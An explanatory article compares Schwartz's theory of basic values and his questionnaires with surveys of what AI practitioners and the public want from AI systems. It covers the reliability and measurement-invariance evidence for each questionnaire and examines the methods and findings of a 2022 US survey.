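# Comparing what AI practitioners and the public want from AI with Schwartz's theory of basic values

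## Basic values, AI values and the comparison between groups

Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem set out his theory of basic human values in 1992, in the field of cross-cultural psychology. He holds that people in every society recognise the same small set of broad goals, and that these goals support or obstruct one another in much the same pattern everywhere. People differ in how much each goal matters to them. Psychologists have tested the theory in dozens of countries, using questionnaires that Schwartz and others wrote for it. In 2022 a group of researchers adapted the survey method to artificial intelligence, asking people who build AI and people who do not how important qualities such as fairness, safety and privacy are in an AI system.

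Researchers use such surveys to find out whether the people who build AI rank its values differently from the people who live with it. Here, a practitioner is someone who builds or researches AI systems for work, usually by their own account. A public sample is a set of respondents whom researchers choose to resemble a general population on stated characteristics, such as age, gender and region.

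Practitioners and the public fairly clearly differ in their outlook on AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults, according to the news report *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). This difference in expectations does not necessarily mean that the two groups hold different values, because an optimist and a pessimist may want the same things from AI and disagree only about whether they will get them.

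### What makes a value basic

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates the definition of basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and act as guiding principles for a person or a group. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz's chapter for the European Social Survey, lists six features of values. Values are beliefs that carry feeling. They refer to desirable goals. They also apply across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns one kind of act or object. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. They also order values by importance. Finally, the relative importance of several values guides what someone does, since almost any act serves some values and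 works against others. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity and security while working somewhat against hedonism and stimulation.

This definition excludes many questions that survey researchers have treated as measures of values. Schwartz's main example is a four-item measure by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who sorted people into materialists (economic and physical security first) and postmaterialists (self-expression and quality of life first) by asking which goals their country should pursue. One of the goals was "fighting rising prices". When other researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs wording produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices wording produced more when inflation was high, so these items are a poor measure of lasting goals because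 the answers depend on current economic conditions.

Schwartz also objects that a goal for one's country is not a personal goal. A respondent who chooses free speech as the most important aim for society may be tolerant and intellectually open, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control. Both objections apply to questions about AI, which also concern a single domain and ask what something other than the respondent should be like.

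### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz derived his ten basic values from three requirements that he thinks every human group must meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. Self-direction comes from both a bodily need for mastery and the demands of acting independently among other people. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, with the narrower values that Schwartz and colleagues divided them into in 2012.

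| Basic value | Defining goal | Higher-order value | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
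| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
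| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Some neighbouring values seem similar at first. Power and achievement both involve social esteem, but Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* ties achievement to showing competence in concrete dealings with others and power to holding a dominant position in the social system. Conformity means deferring to people one meets often, such as parents or bosses, while tradition means deferring to customs and religious ideas. Benevolence applies only to the in-group, while universalism extends beyond it.

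Schwartz concedes that nobody can definitively settle whether the list of values is complete, but he has some evidence that it is. Local researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought the questionnaire had missed, and these correlated, as he had predicted, with values already on the list.

The circle places compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Achievement is next to power because pursuing success for oneself fits well with seeking authority over others. It is far from benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Stimulation is across from tradition because novelty undermines custom. The ten values can be summarised on two axes. One runs from openness to change (independent thought and action, readiness for new experience) to conservation (order, self-restriction, resistance to change). The other runs from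 self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) to self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). The four ends of these axes are the higher-order values. Hedonism shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement, though Schwartz found it nearer to openness in about three quarters of more than 200 samples.

Opposing values conflict in the sense that people cannot pursue them in a single act, but people can and do pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings (Schwartz, 2022).

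The circular order of the values can also be tested. If an outside characteristic correlates with one value, it should correlate similarly with the neighbouring values, and the correlation should fall steadily in both directions towards the opposite side of the circle. Correlations with age in a representative Italian sample of 5,867 people fit this pattern almost exactly. Older people valued tradition more, with a correlation of .26. In one direction round the circle, the correlation falls through benevolence (.14), universalism (.13), self-direction (−.16) and stimulation (−.29) to its lowest point at hedonism (−.35). It then rises through achievement (−.24) and power (−.07) to security (.24) and conformity (.23), which is next to tradition.

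Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from samples in 67 countries. The claim of universality covers this structure and the recognition of the ten values. People can still rank the values differently, which is why comparing two groups is useful.

In 1992, Schwartz wrote that his ten values were arbitrary divisions of a continuum of motives and that a better set might replace them. In 2012, he and his colleagues proposed a set of 19, splitting the broader values where their definitions contained more than one idea and adding humility and face. They tested the set on 6,059 people in ten countries. They could distinguish all 19 values in their analyses, and the results largely supported the predicted order. However, most respondents were students, and some placements remain doubtful. Schwartz and his colleagues saw little earlier evidence, for example, for a separate dependability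 value. Researchers who need less detail can combine neighbouring values to recover the original ten or the four higher-order values.

Distinctions within a basic value, such as whose security a person values, can matter a great deal. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but valuing their own security did not predict that view.

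### Where lists of AI values come from

An AI value, also called a responsible-AI value, is a property that people may want an AI system to have, such as fairness, privacy, transparency or performance. The usual lists of these values come from ethics guidelines, not from a theory of human motivation. Companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish such guidelines in large numbers after 2016.

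Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), the standard early review of these documents, sorted the contents of 84 of them under eleven principles and counted how many documents mentioned each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm, which covers safety and security) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (benefit to people and society) appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. The review is usually cited as evidence of convergence, because the five most common principles each appeared in more than half the documents. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice.

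A later report for the Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents and also found no principle common to all of them. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several such reviews and finds only justice and fairness on every list of core principles. Even this agreement may be superficial, because, as John Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026) notes, fairness is popular as a general idea but causes fierce disputes once people have to apply it to real cases.

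The counts also reflect who wrote the guidelines. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other type of organisation, and government agencies issued 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together account for over a third, and Jobin and colleagues found no document from an African or South American country except through international bodies. The counts measure what organisations chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of what matters most to the people who use AI or are subject to its decisions. A survey that takes its list of values from the guidelines can only show how people rank the values on that list. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) drew mainly on this literature for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, the US survey that adapted Schwartz's method, and they acknowledge that they did not explore which other values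 some groups might have wanted to include.

A more basic difference is that Schwartz asks about goals in the respondent's own life, while Jakesch and colleagues ask about qualities of a product that its developers have to provide. To measure security, for example, Schwartz describes a man to whom it is important "to live in secure surroundings" and who avoids danger, and asks respondents how much this man is like them. Jakesch and colleagues describe a safe AI system as one that performs reliably and whose developers anticipate and reduce the physical, emotional and psychological harms it might cause, and ask how important it is that the system be safe.

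A high rating for the safety of a system therefore does not show which basic value lies behind it. One respondent may be afraid for herself (security), and another may be thinking of strangers the system could injure (universalism). An engineer may see a dangerous product as a professional failure, which is closer to achievement, and someone else may simply think that companies should obey the rules. These examples are hypothetical, but Schwartz saw the same kind of ambiguity in the choice of free speech as a national goal. Because of this ambiguity, using Schwartz's question format is not enough reason to assume that AI values will fall into his circle.

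### Level, priority and trade-off

"Practitioners care less about privacy" could mean at least three things, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

A claim that one group values something less than another could refer to level, how high each group rates the value on the response scale, or to priority, how important the value is relative to the others. Suppose a public sample rates safety 4.6, privacy 4.4 and fairness 4.1 on a five-point scale, and practitioners rate them 4.1, 3.9 and 3.6. The practitioners' ratings are all half a point lower, but the order is the same. Now suppose the practitioners' ratings are 3.9, 3.6 and 4.2. Their average is still lower than the public's, but they rank fairness first instead of last. Saying that practitioners "value responsible AI less" would fit both cases but leave out the different order in the second, which is the more interesting result.

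Rating levels are hard to interpret because people use rating scales differently. Some of Schwartz's respondents rated most values as highly important, others stayed near the middle, and others gave high ratings to only a few. He concludes that researchers should measure the relative importance of basic values. I think the case for doing the same with AI values is less clear, because a person really can care little about all aspects of AI ethics.

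Low ratings might come from a habit of rating things low or from a real lack of concern, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

The remark about privacy could also be about a trade-off, where people must give up some of one value to get more of another. For example, a bank might be able to predict loan repayment more accurately by collecting more sensitive data. If a respondent gives both privacy and performance the top rating, the bank still can't tell whether that person would want it to collect the data. A ranking helps but isn't enough, because the choice also depends on how much of each value is gained or lost. Someone who puts safety first may still reject a tiny gain in safety that would take away most of the user's control. The choice also depends on the setting, since the same person may want accuracy from a medical system and privacy from an advertising one. Jakesch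 and colleagues used a separate task for each of the three, and interpreting a result from any such study requires knowing which task it comes from.

### Why a reliable questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire is reliable when it gives consistent results, for example when the same people answer similarly two weeks later. Reliability is necessary for comparing groups but not sufficient, because two groups can each answer consistently and still understand the questions differently.

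Groups can support the same statement for nearly opposite reasons. Schwartz found an example when he compared Inglehart's items with his own in eleven samples from seven countries. Support for "giving the people more say" in government decisions generally went with self-direction and universalism, but in the Israeli data it was strongest among people who emphasised conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz's tentative explanation is that conservative groups detested the policies of the government of the day and were protesting that nobody listened to them. A comparison of average support would not have shown this difference in motive.

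People may understand values differently even within one country and without a political crisis. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans which of Schwartz's 19 values they saw in social media posts, and found low agreement. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it, but they differed substantially over whether it expressed humility. Identifying a value in a post is a different task from rating how important that value is, so the result does not apply directly to importance ratings. But it makes it risky to assume that everyone who reads a short definition on a screen will understand it the same way.

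Practitioners and the public may well differ in this way. A machine-learning engineer may take "fair" to mean equal error rates across demographic groups, while a loan applicant may take it to mean getting a proper hearing. If engineers rate fairness higher on average, the gap could reflect a stronger commitment to fairness or just a different notion of it. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how groups interpret the values differently. Researchers can test for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a questionnaire relates to what it measures in the same way in each group.

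Surveys that rank values also give limited information about why people put one value before another, according to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who work on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Even when practitioners and the public interpret every question the same way, the gap between them may have little to do with building AI, because practitioners also tend to differ from the public in education, gender and politics.

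## Choosing among Schwartz's questionnaires

Researchers need a questionnaire about respondents' own lives to find out whether practitioners and the public differ in their basic values, and not only in what they want from AI. Schwartz has developed four such questionnaires. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) of 1992, people rate abstract values. In the three versions of his Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they judge how much a described person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four on practical grounds, and the table gives the main points.

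| | SVS | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 40 | 21 | 57 |
| What the respondent reads | Abstract value with a short explanation | Two-sentence portrait | Two-sentence portrait | One-sentence portrait |
| Response scale | −1 to 7 | Six labelled points | Six labelled points | Six labelled points |
| Time taken by 90% of respondents | 10–20 minutes | 4–8 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 4–8 minutes |
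| Basic values intended | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19, or 10 after combining |
| Minimum age | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Suitable online | Problematic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The completion time given for the PVQ-21 may be too low. In his earlier proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz estimated five to six minutes for the same number of items.

### Rating abstract values: the SVS

A typical SVS item is "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate how important it is as a guiding principle in their lives, from 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance), with −1 for a value opposed to their own. Most of the scale is positive because people tend to find most values important and need enough points to distinguish how important each one is.

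Respondents to the SVS first read through the list, choose the value that matters most to them and rate it. Then they look for the value most opposed to their own values and give it −1. If there is none, they choose the least important value and give it 0 or 1. The version of the instructions in McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment* also tells them to use all the numbers and adds that people ordinarily have no more than two values of supreme importance. The two opening choices anchor the remaining ratings. Without them, someone might give a 6 to each of the first ten values and only then reach the one that matters most. But having to read a long list before answering anything makes the SVS awkward online.

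Schwartz designed the SVS to find out whether people distinguish his ten values, and respondents in 20 cultural groups did. It worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. The method relies on people having already put their values into abstract terms and being able to report them directly. This is a serious drawback when comparing practitioners with the public, because the quality of the measurement could differ between the two groups. Most practitioners would probably cope well with a list of abstract nouns, but some of the public would not.

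### Judging a described person: the PVQ

Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the PVQ for people whom the SVS did not suit. Each item briefly describes someone's goals or wishes, and respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" The questionnaire never mentions values, so respondents need no abstract idea of what they value, as long as they can recognise it in someone else. Schwartz simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tested the PVQ on representative samples in South Africa (3,210 people) and Italy, and on 13- to 14-year-olds in Uganda. A few values remained hard to separate among Black South Africans and Ugandan girls, but the results were much closer to Schwartz's theory than those from the SVS in the same countries.

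Respondents compare the described person with themselves so that they focus on the one or two goals in the portrait. If they instead compared themselves with the described person, they might think of their other characteristics, fail to find them in the portrait and overlook the shared value. Four of the six answers express some similarity and two express dissimilarity, again because people tend to endorse values.

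In languages with gendered pronouns, respondents read portraits of people of their own gender, so an online survey has to ask about gender first. The University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, which documents two even shorter portrait scales, recommends letting participants choose their pronouns at the start.

The three versions differ in how many portraits they devote to each value:

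- The PVQ-40 has three to six portraits per value and suits general samples of adolescents and adults. One power item describes a man who always wants to make the decisions and adds, "He likes to be the leader."
- The PVQ-21 has two portraits per value, and three for universalism. Schwartz shortened it for the European Social Survey, a long interview with national samples aged 15 and over. One stimulation item begins, "He looks for adventures and likes to take risks."
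- The PVQ-RR has three portraits for each of the 19 narrower values and suits studies that need finer distinctions. A hedonism item in its one-sentence format is "It is important to her to have a good time."

Single-sentence portraits avoid a possible problem with the older ones, in which one sentence may fit the respondent and the other may not. For example, the power item in the PVQ-21 describes a man who wants to be rich and to own expensive things, but a frugal investor might want only to be rich.

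None of the questionnaires specifies a setting, because basic values apply across situations. Researchers can change the instructions to ask about values at work, but they would have to do so for both groups. If they asked engineers about their values at work and the public about their values in general, they couldn't tell whether a difference in the answers came from the group or the setting.

The SVS and the PVQ give similar results for groups but are not interchangeable for individuals. When Israeli students answered both, their two scores for the same value correlated between .44 and .70. Each of these correlations was higher than any correlation between that value and a different one. But the average importance of the ten values correlated at .95 between the two questionnaires.

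### How reliable the scores are

Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of reliability, increases with the number of items for a value and with how strongly those items correlate with one another. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and compared it with the older questionnaires. Alpha for the ten basic values averaged .76 in the PVQ-RR, .64 in the PVQ-40, .61 in the SVS and .57 in the PVQ-21.

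The low figure for the PVQ-21 is partly due to its design. Schwartz chose items that cover different parts of each value, so they correlate only modestly. In Israeli student data from an early PVQ, alpha for tradition was only .37, but tradition scores taken two weeks apart correlated .81. Across the ten values, the correlations ranged from .66 to .88 over those two weeks, and from .62 to .82 over six weeks in Germany. These students' answers were evidently fairly stable, even though the items for each value varied.

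Random error still makes differences between groups look smaller. In classical test theory, the observed standardized difference equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If an alpha of .57 reflected only random error, a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations would appear as about 0.23. With a reliability of .84, the PVQ-RR's average for the four higher-order values, it would appear as about 0.27. The retest results suggest that the PVQ-21 shrinks differences less than this calculation implies.

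The PVQ-RR's 19 values vary in reliability. Fifteen had an alpha above .60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction in thought did so in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of similar items can capture humility, because it combines self-restraint with putting others first. Achievement's low reliability is a bigger problem for a study of AI practitioners, since professional ambition is an obvious thing to ask them about. All four higher-order values had an alpha above .70 in every group. In the US sample of 6,867 people, 17 of the 19 values had an alpha above .60.

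### Whether the PVQ-RR works alike across cultures

Even reliable scores may not be comparable between groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked comparability with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify which items measure which value and test how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. They ran a separate model for each higher-order value.

Self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation passed the tests of configural invariance (same grouping of items) and metric invariance (same loadings). Self-enhancement failed both. After the researchers allowed for two pairs of items with very similar wording, such as having ambitions and being successful, its fit was acceptable at the configural level and nearly acceptable at the metric level. The unmodified self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and generally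 fitted better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who face scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

No higher-order value passed at the scalar level (same intercepts), which is required for comparing averages. The comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, fell by .07 to .12 from the metric to the scalar model, well over the .01 the researchers allowed. They therefore advise against comparing average scores across all 49 groups, though the order of values within groups and their correlations with other characteristics can be compared.

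Practitioners and the public could still pass despite this failure, because exact equality across 49 cultures and 32 language versions is far harder to achieve than equality between two groups who answer in one language. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not test smaller sets of groups, though they expect that some would pass. Most of their groups were convenience samples from different cultures, so their results are no evidence that two occupational groups in one country would pass.

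The evidence for the circle is stronger. The researchers used multidimensional scaling, which plots values as points, with highly correlated values close together. In the pooled data, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. All 49 groups closely matched the pooled pattern on the first dimension, and 40 did on the second.

### The merged values in the PVQ-21

The PVQ-21 has a strong record of use in national samples, but it cannot reliably separate all ten values. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) analysed the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries from the first round of the European Social Survey. Some values correlated so highly that the statistical model could not treat them as separate. The study found between five and eight distinct values in each country. To analyse all the countries together, it merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition,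 and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values.

The seven-value model held at the configural and metric levels after Davidov and colleagues let four items each count towards a second value. It failed at the scalar level, where the fit index fell from .91 to .82. They could still compare all seven averages when they included only Denmark and Spain and let the intercepts of five items differ. Spaniards, for example, valued security 0.91 points more than Danes on the six-point scale.

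A longer questionnaire seems to let researchers compare more values between groups. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the PVQ-40 to 602 young people in Germany and 602 in Poland, then repeated the analysis with only the 21 items closest to those of the short version. They could compare the two countries' averages for nine of the ten values with the PVQ-40 and for seven with the shorter set. By the usual rule, comparing averages requires at least two items per value that work the same way in both groups. A value with four items can therefore still be compared if two of them work differently, but a value with only two items needs both to work the same way.

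"Nine against seven" overstates the PVQ-40's advantage. Cieciuch and Davidov had to merge conformity and tradition, so the nine values gave only eight separate comparisons, and they dropped six of the 40 items. All respondents were aged 18 to 30, most of them students, and the researchers warn against assuming the same result in other countries.

### Can people tell adjacent values apart?

The merged values led to a dispute about whether the problem lay in people's values or in the questionnaire. In *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) blamed the choice of items. They objected that merging loses the original values, and asked what a combination of power and achievement is supposed to represent.

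Their argument starts with a few correlations from the United Kingdom. The two power items in the PVQ-21 correlate at only .31, the two achievement items at .59, and a power item and an achievement item at about .42 on average. If the items for each value are equally good, the model estimates the correlation between the two values roughly as follows:

correlation between values ≈ .42 ÷ √(.31 × .59) ≈ .98

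The estimate is close to 1 because the two power items have so little in common. One is about being rich and the other about getting respect and obedience. Wealth can bring power, but people may also see it as a sign of success, so the wealth item correlates more with achievement than with the other power item.

Knoppen and Saris then tested this explanation on two samples of German students who had answered all 40 items. With the power items closest to those in the PVQ-21, power and achievement correlated at .89 and .84. When they replaced the wealth item with one about being the leader, the correlations fell to .56 and .52. Similarly, conformity and tradition correlated at 1.0 in both samples when measured with the survey's items, but at about .5 when measured with an alternative set.

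The alternative items separated the values better but, as Knoppen and Saris acknowledge, covered tradition and universalism more narrowly. The tradition items measured humility, and the universalism items measured equality but left out nature and tolerance. Two items are too few to measure a broad value well, so a researcher has to choose between similar items that measure a narrow idea well and varied items that cover the broad value poorly.

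Davidov and Schwartz helped write the reply, *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues, 2012), which largely supported their critics. It repeated the analysis with a representative sample of 1,966 Germans. The wealth item again belonged partly to achievement, and several values again split into narrower parts. There were exceptions, such as conformity, which did not split as it had among students. Items that work for a well-educated group may therefore work differently in the general population.

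In a second study, Beierlein and colleagues gave 325 students new one-sentence items, three for each of 11 values. After dropping two items, they could model all 11 values separately, and no two values correlated above .58. But they chose to measure only one part of several values, such as personal but not national security, and the students were not a representative sample.

Schwartz then co-wrote *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* with these critics (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013). The paper found the same problems in the full PVQ-40 and proposed using it to measure 15 narrower values. The PVQ-RR also measures narrower values, with three closely related items for each of its 19. Knoppen and Saris therefore seem to have been right about the cause of these problems. For existing data, the merged scores remain a reasonable choice. Knoppen and Saris accept either using them or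 dropping power, tradition and universalism and keeping the other seven values.

The PVQ-21 does better under multidimensional scaling. With this method, Schwartz found all ten values in separate regions in 79% of PVQ-21 samples, compared with 44% for the PVQ-40, 30% for the SVS and 80% for the PVQ-RR. However, every PVQ-21 sample had over 1,000 people from a relatively developed country, while most of the other samples had 150 to 300 people from a wider range of countries. Researchers also draw the boundaries between regions themselves, which makes this test more lenient than checking whether two scores are statistically distinct. Comparing average scores requires the stricter test.

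### Which version for which study

The PVQ-RR is the best default for a new study in which basic values are a main topic. It takes no longer than the PVQ-40, is more reliable and can also produce the original ten values. The PVQ-21 is better when most of the survey is about AI and only a few minutes remain for values. It also allows researchers to compare practitioners with a national sample, using the large, public European Social Survey dataset. That comparison is complicated by the interview setting, because 86% of respondents in the first round answered with an interviewer present, and practitioners would probably answer alone online. Whichever version researchers choose, GESIS, the German social science institute, recommends comparing groups on centred scores, which are relative to each person's own average.

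Sample size limits how many values a study can usefully compare, and the practitioner group will usually be the smaller one. Schwartz left out samples of fewer than 150 people when he checked how well each questionnaire separated the values, and he notes that separation is usually better above 500. These figures are rough guides, not power calculations. With 150 practitioners and 1,000 members of the public, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about 0.17 standard deviations, even with ideal random samples. Testing more values also produces more false differences. If the groups did not differ, 19 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false difference per study on average, while four tests would produce about one in every five studies.

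Researchers should therefore report only the four higher-order values when the smaller group has fewer than about 300 people, when the narrower values cannot be told apart in their own data, or when their question is broad, such as whether practitioners are more open to change. Combining narrower values can hide differences that run in opposite directions. For example, practitioners who valued independent thought more than the public but pleasure less might score about the same as the public on openness to change. Researchers can still test a hypothesis about one narrow value if they name that value in advance.

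Higher-order scores measure slightly different things in different versions. In the PVQ-RR, conservation includes face and self-transcendence includes humility, so practitioners and the public need to answer the same version.

The sample sizes in the table are rules of thumb for the smaller group.

| Study | Time for basic values | Smaller group | Version | Values to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
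| Basic values are a main topic | 4–8 minutes | Over 500 | PVQ-RR | 19 or ten, treating humility and personal security with caution |
| Basic values are a main topic, but practitioners are hard to recruit | 4–8 minutes | 150–500 | PVQ-RR | Four higher-order values, plus any narrow value named in advance; the ten if they separate and the group exceeds 300 |
| Mostly about AI, with basic values as background | 2–6 minutes | 150 or more | PVQ-21 | Four higher-order values |
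| Practitioners against a European national sample | 2–6 minutes | Over 300 | PVQ-21 | Seven values, with the three pairs merged |
| Continuation of earlier PVQ-40 research | 4–8 minutes | Over 300 | PVQ-40 | Ten if they separate; otherwise merge conformity with tradition |
| Continuation of earlier SVS research, on paper, with well-educated respondents | 10–20 minutes | Over 300 | SVS | Ten if they separate; otherwise four higher-order values |
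| Any of the above with fewer than 150 practitioners | As above | Under 150 | PVQ-21 or PVQ-RR | Four higher-order values, as exploratory results only |

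## The 2022 US survey that adapted Schwartz's method to AI

Schwartz's questionnaires can show whether practitioners and the public have different goals in life, but not what either group wants from an AI system. Jakesch and colleagues, who worked at Cornell, Harvard and Microsoft Research, asked three groups of Americans what they wanted from AI systems: a public sample, AI practitioners, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data for AI models. They suspected that practitioners, a fairly homogeneous group, were building their own assumptions into definitions of responsible AI, and little was known about other people's priorities.

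The survey results came out in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that practitioners find responsible-AI values less important than the public does and emphasise different ones. The survey had three tasks, and some support this conclusion much more strongly than others.

### Choosing and wording the 12 values

The researchers began with nine of the eleven principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found in ethics guidelines, leaving out sustainability and solidarity. They added performance because developers often use it to compare models and decide whether to deploy them.

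They then wrote a short explanation of each value, borrowing from the published principles of Microsoft, Google, IBM and others, and tested the explanations in four online pilots with 40 to 160 people each. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and could add comments. Many did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence", so the researchers renamed these "safety" and "social good". They also changed "autonomy" to "human autonomy", to avoid confusion with autonomous cars and robots, and dropped trust because it seemed too general and overlapped with transparency and accountability.

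Sustainability and solidarity are nevertheless among the final 12 values, along with fairness, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability, privacy, safety, performance, social good, human autonomy and dignity. Jobin's review counted inclusion as part of justice and fairness, but the survey lists fairness and inclusiveness separately. The separation could affect any task in which people choose a fixed number of values, because someone who cares a lot about equal treatment might use two choices on it, or might pick inclusiveness and leave fairness out.

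The first sentence of each explanation describes a system that has the value, and the next describes what its developers do. For example, a system that respects people's autonomy "avoids reducing their agency", and its developers make sure, as far as possible, that it gives people choices and control over their lives.

The explanations make the values more concrete, but most contain several ideas. A fair system treats everyone equally, does not reinforce stereotypes and works equally well for people of any race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. These requirements can conflict, because a system may have to treat people differently to work equally well for them. An accountable system makes clear who is liable and lets people appeal. Safety includes performing reliably, which is close to the definition of performance as consistently producing good results. The pilots could show that people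 found the explanations clear, but not that everyone had the same part of an explanation in mind when rating it.

### Four applications and three tasks

Jakesch and colleagues wanted people to judge the values in specific situations as well as in general. They described 25 everyday AI systems to pilot participants and kept the ten that people understood best. A second pilot asked which of these were clearest and whether their decisions had serious consequences. The researchers chose four:

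- A medical clinic predicts whether patients have a disease, and the system automatically adjusts thousands of treatment plans.
- A bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and the system automatically rejects thousands of applications.
- A marketing company predicts which advertisements people will respond to.
- A streaming company predicts which films people will enjoy.

The first two are high-stakes and the other two are low-stakes. All four systems make predictions about people from their data. None of them holds a conversation, writes text or acts on a user's behalf, so the results may not apply to the chatbots and agents that most people now think of as AI.

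In the first task, respondents picked the five most important of the 12 values for AI systems in general. They could read an explanation of each value by moving the cursor over it.

In the second task, respondents used a five-point scale to rate how important seven of the values (transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy and performance) were in specific scenarios. Each respondent rated each value only once, rating three in the first scenario they saw, three in the second and one in the third. This kept the survey short (crowdworkers took a median of eight minutes), but it makes individual answers hard to interpret. If someone rates privacy 5 for the clinic and fairness 3 for the streaming company, the gap may have more to do with the clinic than with privacy. Random ordering should average out this effect across a large group, but not for one person.

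In the third task, respondents said what developers should do when two values conflict. For example, collecting less sensitive data protects privacy but may make predictions less accurate. Respondents could answer that developers should definitely or probably prioritise one of the two values, or that they were undecided. The task covered five conflicts taken from earlier research: privacy against performance, privacy against fairness, performance against fairness, safety against autonomy, and safety against transparency. The answers cannot produce a complete ranking of the seven values, because these are only five of the 21 possible pairs and none includes accountability.

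The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios, values and conflicts, and which value came first in each conflict. When performance came first, respondents read about making predictions "possibly accurate", presumably a mistake for "as accurate as possible". Some may have thought the gain in accuracy was uncertain, which would make performance less attractive.

### Who remained after the attention checks

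After reading each scenario, respondents had to identify the system it described. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one of these four checks.

| Sample | Recruited | Analysed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 743 | 516 | 31% |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | 20% |
| Practitioners | 175 | 140 | 20% |

The paper's abstract and Jakesch's 2023 summary of the study give the larger numbers, but all the results come from the smaller ones. The survey company had matched the 743 people to the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The 516 who passed the checks may match it less well, particularly if some people failed because they found the scenarios difficult rather than because they were careless. Practitioners identified themselves as such, and most had answered an open call on Twitter.

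### The five values people picked

In the public sample, 76% of respondents picked safety among their five values, and over 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. If everyone had chosen at random, about 42% of respondents would have picked each value. Crowdworkers made similar choices but picked accountability less often. Practitioners' choices were more spread out. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public, and safety and performance less often.

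These are differences in priority, because everyone made exactly five choices, and a practitioner who chose fairness had to leave something else out. For the same reason, the lower figure for performance may not mean that practitioners had a low opinion of it.

The two groups' lists were still quite similar. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) took the human results from the published charts to compare them with language models' answers. By their reading, practitioners most often picked fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five had performance instead of fairness but was otherwise the same, so the original paper's phrase "a different set of values" is somewhat strong.

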